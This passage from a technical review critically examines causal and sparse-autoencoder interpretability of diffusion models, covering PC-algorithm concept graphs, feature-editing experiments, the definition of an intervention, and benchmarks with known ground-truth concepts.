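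The third condition is the hardest to meet. The simplest theorems require several examples of every combination of features. There are about 6 × 10^55 ways to choose 20 features out of 5,120, but 200,000 prompts with 64 positions each give only 12.8 million activation vectors. Other theorems require far fewer examples, but often assume that features are active at random and independently of one another.

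Concepts in a hierarchy are not independent, and training for sparsity can hide the hierarchy. Suppose the activation for a husky is "dog" plus "husky", and the activation for any other dog is just "dog". With the true directions, a husky needs two active features. If the autoencoder instead learns "dog" and the sum "dog + husky", every dog needs only one, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second solution, in which the "dog" feature is inactive for huskies and the feature activations don't show that a husky is a dog. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar effect in language models, where a feature for the word "lion" can stop a general feature for words starting with L from being active.

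Training may not find the best solution even when that solution is unique. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the autoencoder's loss, which are weight settings that no small change can improve.

### Useful features that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of sparse features is best viewed as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. This is reasonable, because someone who wants a red dress needs one direction that makes dresses red without changing much else, even if another run would find a slightly different one. Two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently and both allow good edits. Combining runs can also help. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed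 activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

Uniqueness matters more for claims about the whole set of features, such as how many concepts a network has, whether it lacks a particular one, or how they are connected. Kong, Xie and colleagues connect sparse features in a causal graph. If their autoencoders were as unstable as those trained on Pythia, more than half of the graph's possible nodes would have no close match after retraining, regardless of whether the directions of the edges were correct.

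## Drawing causal arrows between features and testing them by editing

Even a perfectly stable list of features wouldn't show which concept acts on which. Two published methods add these causal arrows in very different ways. Kong, Chen and colleagues change a word in the prompt and look for changes elsewhere in the picture. Kong, Xie and colleagues record which sparse features are active in thousands of pictures, then run a causal discovery algorithm on the records.

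### Adding "big" to the prompt

Kong, Chen and colleagues drew a graph of the six concepts they had ranked by how late they could add each one to the prompt. To find the arrows, they changed a high-ranked concept and checked which lower ones changed with it. In one prompt, for a cartoon of a dog with wide eyes and a wilting tree with short branches, they changed "a dog" to "a big dog". The eyes changed noticeably and the branches didn't, so they drew an arrow from "dog" to "eyes" and none from "dog" to "branch".

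This is probably not an intervention on "dog". In the paper's own theory, size is a continuous attribute, and the concept graph leaves out continuous attributes. Both prompts specify a dog, so the discrete concept "dog" has the same value in both pictures. Changing that concept would mean replacing or removing the dog. The dog's eyes would then disappear by definition, which is not a causal effect.

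The added word may also affect the eyes directly. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder processes text from left to right, so a new word before "dog" alters the encoding of every later word, including "eyes" and "branches". A bigger dog also has bigger eyes as a matter of geometry. One could test whether "big" has a specific effect by instead making a change that should not matter, such as replacing "a dog" with "one dog", and measuring how much the eyes and branches change over many random seeds.

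The ranking determines the direction of the arrows. The editing test doesn't check that direction, because the researchers changed only the higher concept and watched the lower one. Asking for narrow eyes and checking whether the breed changes would test the reverse. The method also can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate concept. For example, "dog" might affect the head, which then affects the eyes.

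Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use total cholesterol to illustrate a more general difficulty, which is that the effect of changing a variable can depend on how one changes it. In their simplified model, one extra unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2, and one extra unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. The two vary independently and by the same amount in the population, so the score rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of total cholesterol. But raising the total by one unit changes the score by +2 if the added unit is all LDL and by −1 if it is all HDL. "Change the dog" is ambiguous in the same way, because one can enlarge the dog, turn it around or make it a poodle, and each would affect the eyes differently.

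### The PC algorithm on three variables

Kong, Xie and colleagues use the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which infers arrows from data without any intervention. With three variables it works like this:

1. Draw a line between every pair.
2. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent.
3. Delete the line between two variables if they become independent once the third is held fixed.
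4. If A and B are each linked to C but not to each other, check whether holding C fixed was what made A and B independent. If it wasn't, C must be their common effect, so draw arrows from A and B into C.

With more variables, the algorithm holds larger sets of them fixed in step 3, and afterwards adds any arrows needed to avoid loops and extra common effects.

Suppose a "cat face" feature is active in half of all pictures. When it is active, an "eyes" feature and a "mouth" feature are each active 80% of the time, independently of each other. Otherwise each is active 10% of the time. Overall, "eyes" is active in 45% of pictures, but in 72% of those where "mouth" is active, so the line between them survives step 2. Among pictures with an active "cat face" feature, "eyes" is active 80% of the time whatever "mouth" does, and among the rest 10% of the time. Step 3 therefore deletes the line, which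 leaves

eyes – cat face – mouth

without arrows, because all the graphs in which the face isn't a common effect are Markov equivalent.

Common effects are the only patterns that give PC a direction to start from. Let "snow" and "dog" each be active in half of the pictures, independently, and let "sled" be active in 80% of the pictures with both and 10% of the others. Step 2 deletes the line between snow and dog. But among pictures with an active "sled" feature, "dog" is active 89% of the time with snow and 50% of the time without it. Holding "sled" fixed makes the other two dependent, so PC draws

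snow → sled ← dog

This reasoning is valid only if the recorded variables include every common cause of any two of them, and the data were not selected by a common effect of two recorded variables. The data must also be faithful to the graph, and the statistical tests must give the right answers.

### From sparse features to a graph

Kong, Xie and colleagues train three autoencoders, for steps 899, 500 and 100. Each has 5,120 features and keeps the ten most active (K = 10). Training each autoencoder takes about eight hours on one GPU, and PC then runs on an ordinary laptop.

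They build the graph from 10,000 prompts. For each picture, they list the top K features at each of the three steps. Each feature becomes a variable that is 1 if the feature is on the picture's list and 0 if it isn't. They then run PC on the resulting table to look for links across the three steps.

To interpret the graph, the researchers collect prompts about a concept, such as a cat, and find the features that appear consistently in the resulting pictures. They then follow the links to related features and check where in the picture each one is active. In their main example, a feature at step 899 covers a cat's whole face, one at step 500 covers the middle of the face, and two at step 100 cover the eyes and the mouth.

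The graph's arrows can't describe both the network's computation and the causal structure in the selection theorem. In the theorem, parts cause wholes, so the arrows must run from the eyes to the face. But Stable Diffusion computes its features at step 899 before those at step 500, and those before the ones at step 100, so arrows that describe its computation must run from the whole face to the eyes. The theorem also treats photographs as data that have passed a selection, which PC doesn't allow for. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for selection and hidden causes, but usually leaves the direction of more arrows undetermined.

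The order of the steps can be used to check the arrows' directions. PC doesn't use that order, so one could count how many of its arrows run backwards, for example from a feature at step 100 to one at step 899. Every such arrow is wrong as a description of the computation. If about half of the arrows between steps ran backwards, the directions would be no better than chance.

### Where false arrows could come from

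A prompt can activate features at several steps. Suppose half of the prompts mention a beach, and a "sea" feature at step 899 and a "sand" feature at step 100 are each active for 90% of those prompts and 10% of the others. If neither feature affects the other, "sand" is active in half of all pictures, but in 82% of those with an active "sea" feature. The prompt isn't a variable in the table, and no variable in the table fully explains the connection, so PC keeps a line between the two features.

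The starting noise is another common cause. It influences where objects appear, and traces of it remain in the noisy image from step to step. The sampler that Kong, Xie and colleagues use adds fresh noise between steps, so some of the variation in later features doesn't come from earlier ones. But noise added shortly after step 899 can still affect features at both step 500 and step 100.

One could measure what share of the links comes from the prompt by generating two pictures from each prompt with different random noise. The list for step 899 from one picture would then be combined with the list for step 500 from the other. No feature in one picture can affect a feature in the other, so any link PC still finds between the steps must come from the prompt or from a statistical error.

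The top-K lists also create dependence between features, because a feature that gets a place takes it from another. If 20 equally strong features with independent activations share a fixed number of places, the correlation between any two entries in the table is −1/19, or about −0.05. With 10,000 pictures, any correlation beyond about ±0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so PC would link these features even though their activations are independent.

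Reducing each feature to 0 or 1 causes a different error. Suppose a "cat face" feature has strength 0, 1 or 2, each equally often, and the "eyes" and "mouth" features are each active with probability 10%, 50% or 90% respectively, independently of each other at any given strength. The table records only whether the face feature is active at all. Among pictures where the face feature is active, "eyes" is active 76% of the time if "mouth" is active and 57% of the time if it isn't. PC therefore keeps a false line between eyes and mouth, although the exact strength of the face feature would have explained their correlation.

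The denoising process also links the steps, because the network passes a slightly cleaner image from each step to the next, though not its activations. A patch of fur in that image can activate one fur feature at step 899 and another at step 500. The link between these features may reflect a real influence, since the earlier step helped produce the fur. But it doesn't necessarily mean that one concept is more abstract than the other, because the link would also appear if both features represented the same concept.

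Finally, the roughly 1,400 features that Kong, Xie and colleagues found in the top-ten lists make nearly a million pairs to test. If a test wrongly finds dependence in 1% of unrelated pairs, almost 10,000 false links could pass the first round, though later rounds would delete some of them. Running PC on a table with each column shuffled separately would show how many links remain by chance. Running the whole procedure on a U-Net with random weights would show how much structure comes from the images and the method alone.

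### Switching features off

Edits can address some of these doubts, which correlations can't settle. Kong, Xie and colleagues generated pictures from 10,000 prompts, switched off the most active feature at one of the three steps, and compared the results with the originals. In a separate test, they measured how much of the picture the most active features cover.

| Step | Area covered by the top feature | Average area, top ten | LPIPS | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
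|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 (mostly noise) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.220 | 0.948 | 0.903 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 100 (mostly image) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

LPIPS uses a trained network's features to measure how different two pictures look, and is 0 for identical pictures. CLIP and DINO similarity compare the pictures' content and are 1 for identical ones. By these measures, switching off a feature at step 899 changed the picture far more than at step 100. The researchers take this and the larger area as support for a hierarchy from global concepts to local details.

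Area is a weak measure of abstraction, because a feature for blue sky could cover half a picture and one for a distant dog only a few cells. The difference between steps 500 and 100 is also small. At step 899, features may be spread out simply because the image is still too noisy for anything to have a clear location.

The difference in LPIPS is much larger, but an early change has more steps in which to spread. Even a random texture with no objects shows this effect. Suppose the texture is normally distributed and a broad pattern in it has variance C. With deterministic sampling, a small change to that pattern at step t is multiplied by

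√(C / (a_t · C + 1 − a_t))

in the finished image, where a_t is again the share of the image's variance that remains. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a_t is about 0.014 at step 899, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.90 at step 100. For a pattern with C = 100, the multipliers are about 6.5, 1.9 and 1.1. The same edit therefore has six times the effect at the earliest step without any hierarchy of concepts. That is well short of the hundredfold difference in LPIPS, but LPIPS doesn't grow in proportion to the change, and in a real network a small early change can turn into a different object.

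The experiment lacks a control that makes random edits of the same size. At each step, one could add to the activations a random vector with the same length as the switched-off feature's contribution, then measure LPIPS again. If random edits also gave values near 0.220, 0.020 and 0.002, the experiment would show only that early changes matter more. If switching off features at step 899 changed the picture much more than random edits did, and switching off features at step 100 didn't, that would be evidence about the features themselves.

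Tinaz and colleagues provide another reason not to assume that features with small effects represent low-level concepts. Features from late in the generation process predicted a picture's layout best, but editing them barely changed the layout because the picture was nearly finished. Edits in the middle stage could also have unintended effects. When they tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the target area became a book.

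They also needed strong edits to control layout early on. They suspect that information bypasses an edit through the U-Net's skip connections and through the unprompted prediction used in guidance. An edit may therefore have a weak effect because the same information was available elsewhere in the network, even if the feature represents an important concept.

### Sparsity and more selective edits

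To test the role of sparsity, Kong, Xie and colleagues trained more autoencoders at step 500, with K = 4 and K = 100. They generated 100 pictures of pandas and measured how much the features' regions overlapped and how much of the picture they covered in total.

| K | Overlap between features | Share of picture covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26% ± 17 |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 48% ± 13 |
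| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37% ± 17 |

The features overlap much more at K = 100 than at K = 10, but the difference in overlap between K = 4 and K = 10 is small. If the ± values are standard deviations over the 100 pictures, that small difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Coverage differs more clearly between K = 4 and K = 10. Kong, Xie and colleagues conclude that moderate sparsity gives the most interpretable graph, with too many links at K = 100 and too few at K = 4.

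This advice is useful for anyone who wants a readable graph, but it raises a problem for the paper's description of the graph as "innate", because the graph changed with K even though the diffusion model and the pandas were the same in all three cases. Low overlap also doesn't show that the features are the right ones, since cutting every picture into a grid of squares would give no overlap and complete coverage.

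The researchers also tested three edits, using CLIP to score how similar each edited picture remained to the original. A higher score means the edit preserved more of the original. They compared their method, which edits a feature only at its own step, with ordinary text guidance and with sparse features used without the hierarchy.

| Edit | Text guidance | Features without hierarchy | Features with hierarchy |
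|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tabby pattern to a cat | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Add mountains | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Replace a rock with a tree stump | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

The hierarchical method has the highest average each time, and its pictures matched the requested text about as well as those from the other methods. The advantage is clearest for mountains. For the tree stump, it is only 0.01 over features without the hierarchy, less than the error bars, and for the tabby pattern it is 0.02 over text guidance. The averages can really differ even when the error bars on individual pictures are wide, but judging whether they do would require the number of pictures.

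Even a real difference wouldn't show that the arrows are right. An edit at one step disturbs the picture less often than an edit at every step, so it should preserve more. A fairer comparison would make single-step edits of the same strength at the step the graph recommends and at the other two. To test the arrows, one could compare edits guided by the graph with edits guided by a graph with shuffled links.

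Suppressing nudity features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share of pictures flagged by a nudity detector from 88% to 1% on one set of adversarial prompts. Pictures generated from ordinary prompts still matched those prompts at least as well as before.

The method also works on Flux.1-Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters that generates a picture in four steps. Kong, Xie and colleagues trained autoencoders with 12,288 features and K = 20 on the activations of one block, about a third of the way through the network. Suppressing one feature reduced the share of flagged pictures on the same prompts from 52% to 7%, and quality on ordinary prompts fell slightly. So such edits don't require a U-Net. But the researchers suppressed this feature at three of the four steps, so the result isn't evidence that nudity belongs to a particular level of the hierarchy.

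### A handle or a variable

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a direction that controls a model's behaviour and an internal variable that the model uses in its computation. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to image generators. If adding a vector to the activations reliably makes dogs' eyes blue, this shows that the vector can control eye colour. It doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction to represent eye colour, that no other direction would have the same effect, or that the direction encodes nothing else.

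They suggest further tests of whether the direction still works on unfamiliar inputs, whether it leaves other concepts alone, and whether edits combine as expected. Some of the edits by Kong, Xie and colleagues resemble these tests. One edit strengthened a feature for a whole cup and weakened one for ice cubes, which produced a new version of the cup without ice. They also reused the same feature across different scenes to add fire or mountains. A systematic test would measure how often such combinations work and how much they change things they shouldn't.

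Joshi and colleagues also propose that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. Steering may need only a group of directions that together contain a concept, whereas changing one specific piece of knowledge requires separate variables. If so, a method could remove nudity successfully with only block-wise identifiability, where several related concepts are mixed inside the group. Successful removal therefore can't show that Kong, Xie and colleagues have achieved the component-wise identifiability stated in their theorem.

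### Deciding in advance what counts as an intervention

Suppose someone strengthens an "eyes" feature and the fur changes too, even though the graph has no arrow from eyes to fur. This looks like a refutation of the graph, but a defender can reply that the edit accidentally changed the fur feature as well, so it wasn't an intervention on the eyes alone.

Jørgensen and colleagues open their paper with a dialogue about this move. Sofia is certain that A causes B and predicts that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. Omar does something to B, and A changes. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A by mistake. He keeps trying until A stays the same, and she takes this as proof that she was right, although she would have accepted no other result.

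The paper makes the problem precise by separating actions in the world from interventions in a model. An interpretation is a rule that determines which actions count as which interventions. Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention only if the result matches the model's prediction. Under this rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every test, whichever way its arrows point. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that anyone who accepts several reasonable-sounding requirements must adopt this circular rule. The requirements include that an action that behaves exactly like an intervention should count as that intervention, and that an action should not count as two interventions with different effects. Anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one of them.

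They therefore define a causal representation relative to a set of interventions and an interpretation, which determines which actions count as those interventions. A representation is causal in this sense if some causal model of its variables correctly predicts the result of every such action. Identifiability doesn't guarantee this. A theorem may show that data from certain conditions determine the variables, but the model can still mispredict the result of an action outside those conditions. A system can also have several causal representations, some of them useless. For example, a representation that is always zero qualifies because its model never makes a wrong prediction.

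For sparse features, researchers could decide before looking at any results what counts as intervening on one feature alone. The rule might be to add the feature's direction at its own step, with a strength within the range seen in ordinary pictures. The graph's predictions could then be tested. For example, strengthening "cat face" at step 899 should change the later features that its arrows lead to and no others, apart from chance variation. If editing "eyes" changed a fur feature with no path connecting the two, that would count against either the graph or the rule, and the researchers would have to state which one they were revising.

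### Three meanings of "causal"

Much of the disagreement about these graphs comes from using one word for three different claims.

The most modest claim is that a feature affects the picture. Editing tests this directly, and the results leave little doubt that some features do. When Kong, Xie and colleagues strengthened an "eye" feature, the shape and colour of a cat's eyes changed while the rest of the face stayed the same. Random controls would show how specific such effects are.

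A stronger claim is that the graph describes the network's computation, so that an arrow from "cat face" to "eyes" means that the earlier feature affects the later one. Editing can support this claim too, but the experimenter has to measure the later features as well as the finished picture. One could edit many features at step 899, measure the features at steps 500 and 100, and check whether features linked to the edited ones change more than unlinked features with similar activity. To test whether "cat face" influences the picture through the "eyes" feature, one could strengthen "cat face" while holding "eyes" at the value it would have had without the edit. If the eyes in the picture changed as much as they did when the "eyes" feature was free to change, the effect must not depend on that feature. The published examples of edited pictures fit the graph, but they would also fit many other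 graphs in which early features have broad effects.

Kong, Xie and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the graph describes the real-world process that produced the photographs. They define the true latent variables as factors of that process, such as a person's age or an object's pose, and call its structure "innate". *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a similar aim for the whole field, that changing one learned factor should correspond to changing one underlying causal factor, and that the effects should follow the true causal structure.

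Editing the network can't show which way the causal arrows point in the world. Imagine two worlds that produce the same photographs and captions. In the first, a dog's breed causes its eyes and fur. In the second, eyes and fur cause breed, and breed determines which dogs get photographed. Dyeing a dog's fur could change its breed only in the second world. But a network trained on the same files, in the same order and from the same starting weights, would be identical in both worlds, so every edit to it would also give the same result in both.

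Kong, Xie and colleagues accept that nobody can directly check assumptions about an unobserved process. They defend their assumptions by arguing that concepts plausibly have few direct causes, that enforcing sparsity produced a meaningful hierarchy whereas a dense graph had been hard to read, and that intervention is a standard way to validate causal claims. They regard control over the output as evidence that their features are "meaningful causal levers of the generative process".

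That conclusion is fair if "generative process" means the diffusion model, but not if it means the process behind the photographs, because the researchers intervened on the model. The readable hierarchy is also weak evidence, because they had judged the settings for K partly by how readable the graph was. Supporting arrows between real concepts would require data in which the concepts themselves changed, such as pictures of the same dogs before and after someone dyed their fur.

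## Tests on data whose concepts are known

A simulation can supply data whose concepts are known, because whoever writes it chooses every variable and can render the same dog twice with different fur. Researchers can then check a network's features against the simulator's variables.

### A small map on top of a frozen video model

In October 2026, Sandilya and colleagues asked whether a finished diffusion model can be given identifiable coordinates without retraining it. Their method has three steps:

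1. Train a diffusion model on videos of a simulated system, then freeze it.
2. Run the model in reverse to turn each frame into noise, x, which serves as the frame's latent.
3. Train a small network, h, that turns the latent into a short list of coordinates, z = h(x).

The latents in this study are the starting noise, so it doesn't examine the bottleneck or sparse features that the claim about image concepts relies on. The diffusion model is also "pretrained" only in a narrow sense, because it was trained on videos of the same simulated system.

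The small network learns from an auxiliary signal, such as the time of each frame. Time-contrastive learning (TCL) trains it to identify which stretch of time a latent came from. Generalized contrastive learning (GCL) trains it to distinguish real pairs of latent and signal from mismatched ones. CEBRA trains it to place frames with similar signals close together.

The tests used three systems. The falling body has six variables (its position and velocity in three directions), and its auxiliary signals are gravity and time. The robot arm has 25 variables, and its auxiliary signals are time and the position and velocity of objects. Microduck, a two-legged walking robot, has six variables, such as forward velocity and body height, and receives three commands. The table compares TCL with iVAE, a variational autoencoder that uses auxiliary signals and doesn't need a diffusion model. The last column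 shows the average number of correct links over five runs, calculated from the published F1 scores.

| System | Method | MCC | R-squared | Links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | TCL | 0.694 | 0.998 | 3 of 3 |
| Falling body | iVAE | 0.714 | 0.998 | 2.8 of 3 |
| Robot arm | TCL | 0.679 | 1.000 | 4.3 of 7 |
| Robot arm | iVAE | 0.678 | 1.000 | 4.9 of 7 |
| Walking robot | TCL | 0.628 | 1.000 | 10 of 13 |
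| Walking robot | iVAE | 0.626 | 1.000 | 9.8 of 13 |

GCL scored about the same as TCL, and iVAE did as well as either, so these scores give no reason to think that diffusion latents are especially good for recovering the state. Sandilya and colleagues don't claim that they are. They aimed to add coordinates to a model that can still generate videos.

The small network's only input is the latent, so an R-squared near 1 means that the latents contain almost the whole state. This is unsurprising for positions, because the conversion to noise is nearly reversible and should keep most of what the frame shows. It is more puzzling for velocities, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. If the falling body always starts from rest, its speed can be worked out from its height, but it is harder to see how one frame of a walking robot could determine its velocity almost perfectly.

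The study reports no scores for the raw latents, so it shows little about how they organise this information. The added map clearly matters, because CEBRA, applied to the same latents, reached an R-squared of only 0.76 on the falling body.

An MCC of 0.63 to 0.70 is about what a model would score if it rotated two independent factors by 45 degrees. It doesn't prove that the coordinates are mixed, because a curved but one-to-one relation also lowers the score. One could check by fitting a flexible curve to predict each true variable from its matched coordinate alone. The coordinates would be separate if this worked almost perfectly, and mixed if the prediction needed several of them.

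The state may also be largely predictable from the auxiliary signals. A body that falls from rest has speed g·t and has fallen a distance of ½·g·t², where g is gravitational acceleration and t is time. A network that learns to recognise g and t from the latents has therefore learned most of what there is to know about the state. It would help to know how well the signals alone predict the state.

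The paper's theorem assumes that each variable's next value has some independent randomness. The published equations for the falling body have none, so the theorem doesn't apply and can't explain the good result there.

### What the recovered graphs show

Sandilya and colleagues aligned the learned coordinates with the true state variables before looking for links. This explains how they could recover the exact graph with an MCC of only 0.69. If the learned coordinates are a rotation of the true variables, the alignment can undo the rotation, and the search then works on nearly the true variables. The result confirms that the learned coordinates contain the information needed to find the graph, but doesn't show that they would have given the right graph without the alignment.

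The search also received the number of causes of each variable and, for the falling body and the robot arm, the information that every variable depends on its own previous value. For the falling body, the method then only had to pick one cause for each of the three positions from five other variables. The right answer was the velocity in the same direction. Random picks would get all three right once in 125 tries on average, and their average F1 would be 0.73, because six of the nine links were given. Several of the comparison methods scored between 0.71 and 0.76, about the same as random picks.

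The robot arm was harder, with seven causes to find and 24 candidates for each. The method found 4.3 of the seven on average, a partial success given that random picks would find only 0.3.

Nobody had a complete graph for the walking robot, so the researchers derived the reference graph from the simulator's true state and from tests in which they changed the commands. A score of 10 out of 13 therefore partly measures whether similar analyses of the learned coordinates and the true state produce the same graph.

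They also tested whether the coordinates predict what happens when a command changes. They restarted the walking robot from the same state in 100 pairs of runs, changed one command in one run of each pair, and compared the velocities over the next second. A model given the aligned TCL coordinates and the commands made the prediction.

| Change in command | Effect on velocity after 1 second, simulator | Predicted effect | Relative error over the second |
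|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, +0.25 | 0.0461 | 0.0281 | 0.57 |
| Forward, −0.25 | −0.0129 | −0.0042 | 0.71 |
| Sideways, +0.17 | 0.0084 | 0.0107 | 0.57 |
| Sideways, −0.17 | −0.0049 | −0.0014 | 0.40 |

A model that always predicted no effect would have a relative error of 1. The predictions have the right sign and smaller errors than that, but three of the four are much too small. The prediction for the immediate effect of the forward command was even less accurate, at 0.0025 instead of 0.0273. Part of the error comes from the coordinates, because a model trained on the true state did much better for forward commands. For the backward command, its error was about a fifth as large.

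Getting the sign right is fairly easy here. The commands were within the range used in training, and the model received them as inputs, so it only had to learn that a forward command moves the robot forward. The test gives better evidence about the learned dynamics than about whether each coordinate represents one physical variable.

### The same problem without a diffusion model

The falling body and the robot arm come from *CausalVerse*, a benchmark by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) with 24 simulated scenes, about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos, and a known causal graph for each scene. The researchers used three kinds of image, such as a cylinder compressing a spring, to compare methods for recovering causes without labels. A network trained on the true variables reached an average MCC and R-squared of 0.99, so the images contain the necessary information. The best unsupervised method,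 from earlier work by Kong, Xie and others, reached an R-squared of 0.91 but an MCC of only 0.58. A contrastive method had a higher R-squared (0.97) but a lower MCC (0.43). High R-squared with low MCC therefore also occurs outside diffusion latents.

A method that relies on sparse connections came last, with an MCC of 0.26 and an R-squared of 0.32. The true graphs weren't designed to be sparse, so this isn't a fair test of sparsity. But the result suggests that applying a sparsity constraint to photographs is risky without knowing whether their causes are sparse.

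The benchmark can also show whether a theorem's conditions matter in practice. The method from Kong, Xie and others needs more than twice as many settings as variables that change between them. When Chen, Deng and colleagues rendered the spring scene with enough settings, the MCC rose clearly. In pictures of people indoors, giving the method wrong labels for the rooms did more harm than using only one room, and its R-squared fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

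On videos of a falling body, iVAE had an MCC of 0.19 and an R-squared of 0.52 in this benchmark, against 0.71 and 0.998 in the study by Sandilya and colleagues. TCL had an MCC of 0.17 in the benchmark and 0.69 in that study, while IDOL scored 0.25 in one and 0.31 in the other. The auxiliary signals are a likely reason for the larger differences, since iVAE and TCL depend on them, though the training setups may differ in other ways too. Whatever the cause, knowing which method was used does little to predict how well it will recover the variables.

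Real measurements make the problem harder. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarizers. Apart from noise, five settings determine each photograph: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the two polarizer angles. The researchers chose how the settings depended on one another, so they knew the true causal graph.

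They tested a method by Buchholz and others that uses interventions on each of the five settings, which give it far more help than a collection of photographs would. With 60,000 real images, its MCC was 0.285, and it produced a very different graph in each of five runs. With images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, its MCC was 0.891. Camera noise and a flickering lamp were apparently enough to make the method fail, because its theory assumes that the settings determine the image exactly. The theorems about image concepts make the same kind of assumption.

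Two other methods did little better. One recovered the light's colours but missed the polarizer angles, even though it received sensor readings that measured the angles almost perfectly. The other failed on both the real and the simulated data. Yet a network given the correct settings during training could read all five from the images. Gamella and colleagues point out that only failure is really informative in such a simple system, since success wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. They didn't test a diffusion model. The more recent *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the benchmark's sensor readings instead of its images.

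### Diffusion models trained on simple shapes

Other researchers have trained diffusion models from scratch on images of simple shapes. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used three concepts with two values each: circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They gave the model these values as labels, trained it on four of the eight combinations, and tested whether it could generate the other four.

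It learned combinations that differed from a training example in one concept by about the 20th pass through the data, and those that differed in two by about the 40th. The second ability appeared suddenly. The researchers explain this with a simple model. If the chance of learning one concept in each step is p, the chance of having learned all n concepts after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If three concepts each have an independent 50% chance of being in place, the chance that all three are is 12.5%. At 90% each, it is 73%. Gradual improvement on each concept can therefore produce a sudden improvement on all three together.

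The results depended heavily on which combinations of concepts were in the training data. In one experiment, one value of a concept appeared only with triangles in training, and the model then drew triangles even when asked to combine that value with a circle. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations didn't solve the problem, because it overwrote what the model had learned before.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied how quickly such models learn each concept. They measured how much the image changes when a concept changes, which they call the concept signal. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the model learn colour faster, and increasing the difference between large and small made it learn size faster. The order in which the model learned the concepts therefore depended on how much each one changed the pixels. A network may learn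 an abstract concept early simply because it is also the most visible one.

They also tried two ways of getting the network to draw small blue circles, a combination missing from training. Ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and failed in others. Adding a "blue" direction to the encoded prompt worked in every run, after about 6,000 steps. So a network can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and editing is a useful way to find it. But the researchers knew which concepts existed and supplied them as labels, so the edits don't show that the concepts could have been discovered from the activations.

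When the word "red" was hidden in the prompts for red triangles, the model produced purple triangles, and eventually red ones, when asked for a blue triangle. Captions for real photographs also omit such words, since few people mention that a strawberry is red.

Liang and Fiete (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, examined the internal representation more closely. Each image showed one blurry dot, and the model received the dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates. During successful training, the activations first had no clear structure, then formed a disordered two-dimensional surface, and finally an ordered one. However, the model learned the two coordinates together even when one varied more evenly in the data than the other, which suggests that it didn't fully separate them. In a similar task, *Compositional Generalization via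 Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) added images of stripes that each showed only one coordinate. The network then performed better on dots in unfamiliar positions, so training on data that separate two factors can help a network separate them too.

In the newest of these studies, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion transformers on shapes that varied in size, position, angle, number, colour and form. Accuracy on new combinations of colour and form depended on the variety of combinations in the training data. With about 15,000 images in every case, accuracy was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours and 100% when it had appeared in at least six.

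Some concepts were entangled outside the training range, although tests within it had not shown this. When a model had to place an object further out than any in training, the share of objects with the right size fell from nearly 100% to 9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar. In a model with four concepts, the same kind of request reduced accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% but left colour at 100%. Asking for an unfamiliar size didn't affect position.

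Their experiment with rotated arrows is even more relevant to identifiability, because the models learned different functions that agreed on the training range. Ten models, trained the same way from different random starts, all drew angles between 45 and 315 degrees correctly. At other angles, four stayed within 2 degrees on average, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three failed badly near 0.

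*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) extends such tests to faces and videos and compares several kinds of generator. Nearly all this work measures the generated images rather than the network's internal features, and supplies the concepts as labels. Wang, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their work on digits and faces, where the basic factors were known in advance. The concepts are also all at the same level, so these experiments can show that a network combines or confuses concepts, but not that it has discovered a hierarchy.

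### A decisive experiment

A better test would train diffusion models on images from a known hierarchy, extract features without labels, and only then compare them with the truth. Consider cartoon dogs that always stand in the same place:

- Breed has two equally likely values.
- Head type and coat type each have three values. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in one breed, and 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in the other.
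- Head type influences the ears, eyes and muzzle, and coat type influences the back, legs and tail. Each detail has three clearly different forms. It has the usual form for its type with probability 80%, and each other form with probability 10%.
- Lighting and line thickness vary smoothly within fixed limits, independently of everything else.

All 729 combinations of details can occur, each detail has its own part of the picture, and every higher concept has enough neighbours to be detectable. This design meets the conditions of the theory by Kong, Chen and colleagues, including those needed to repair it.

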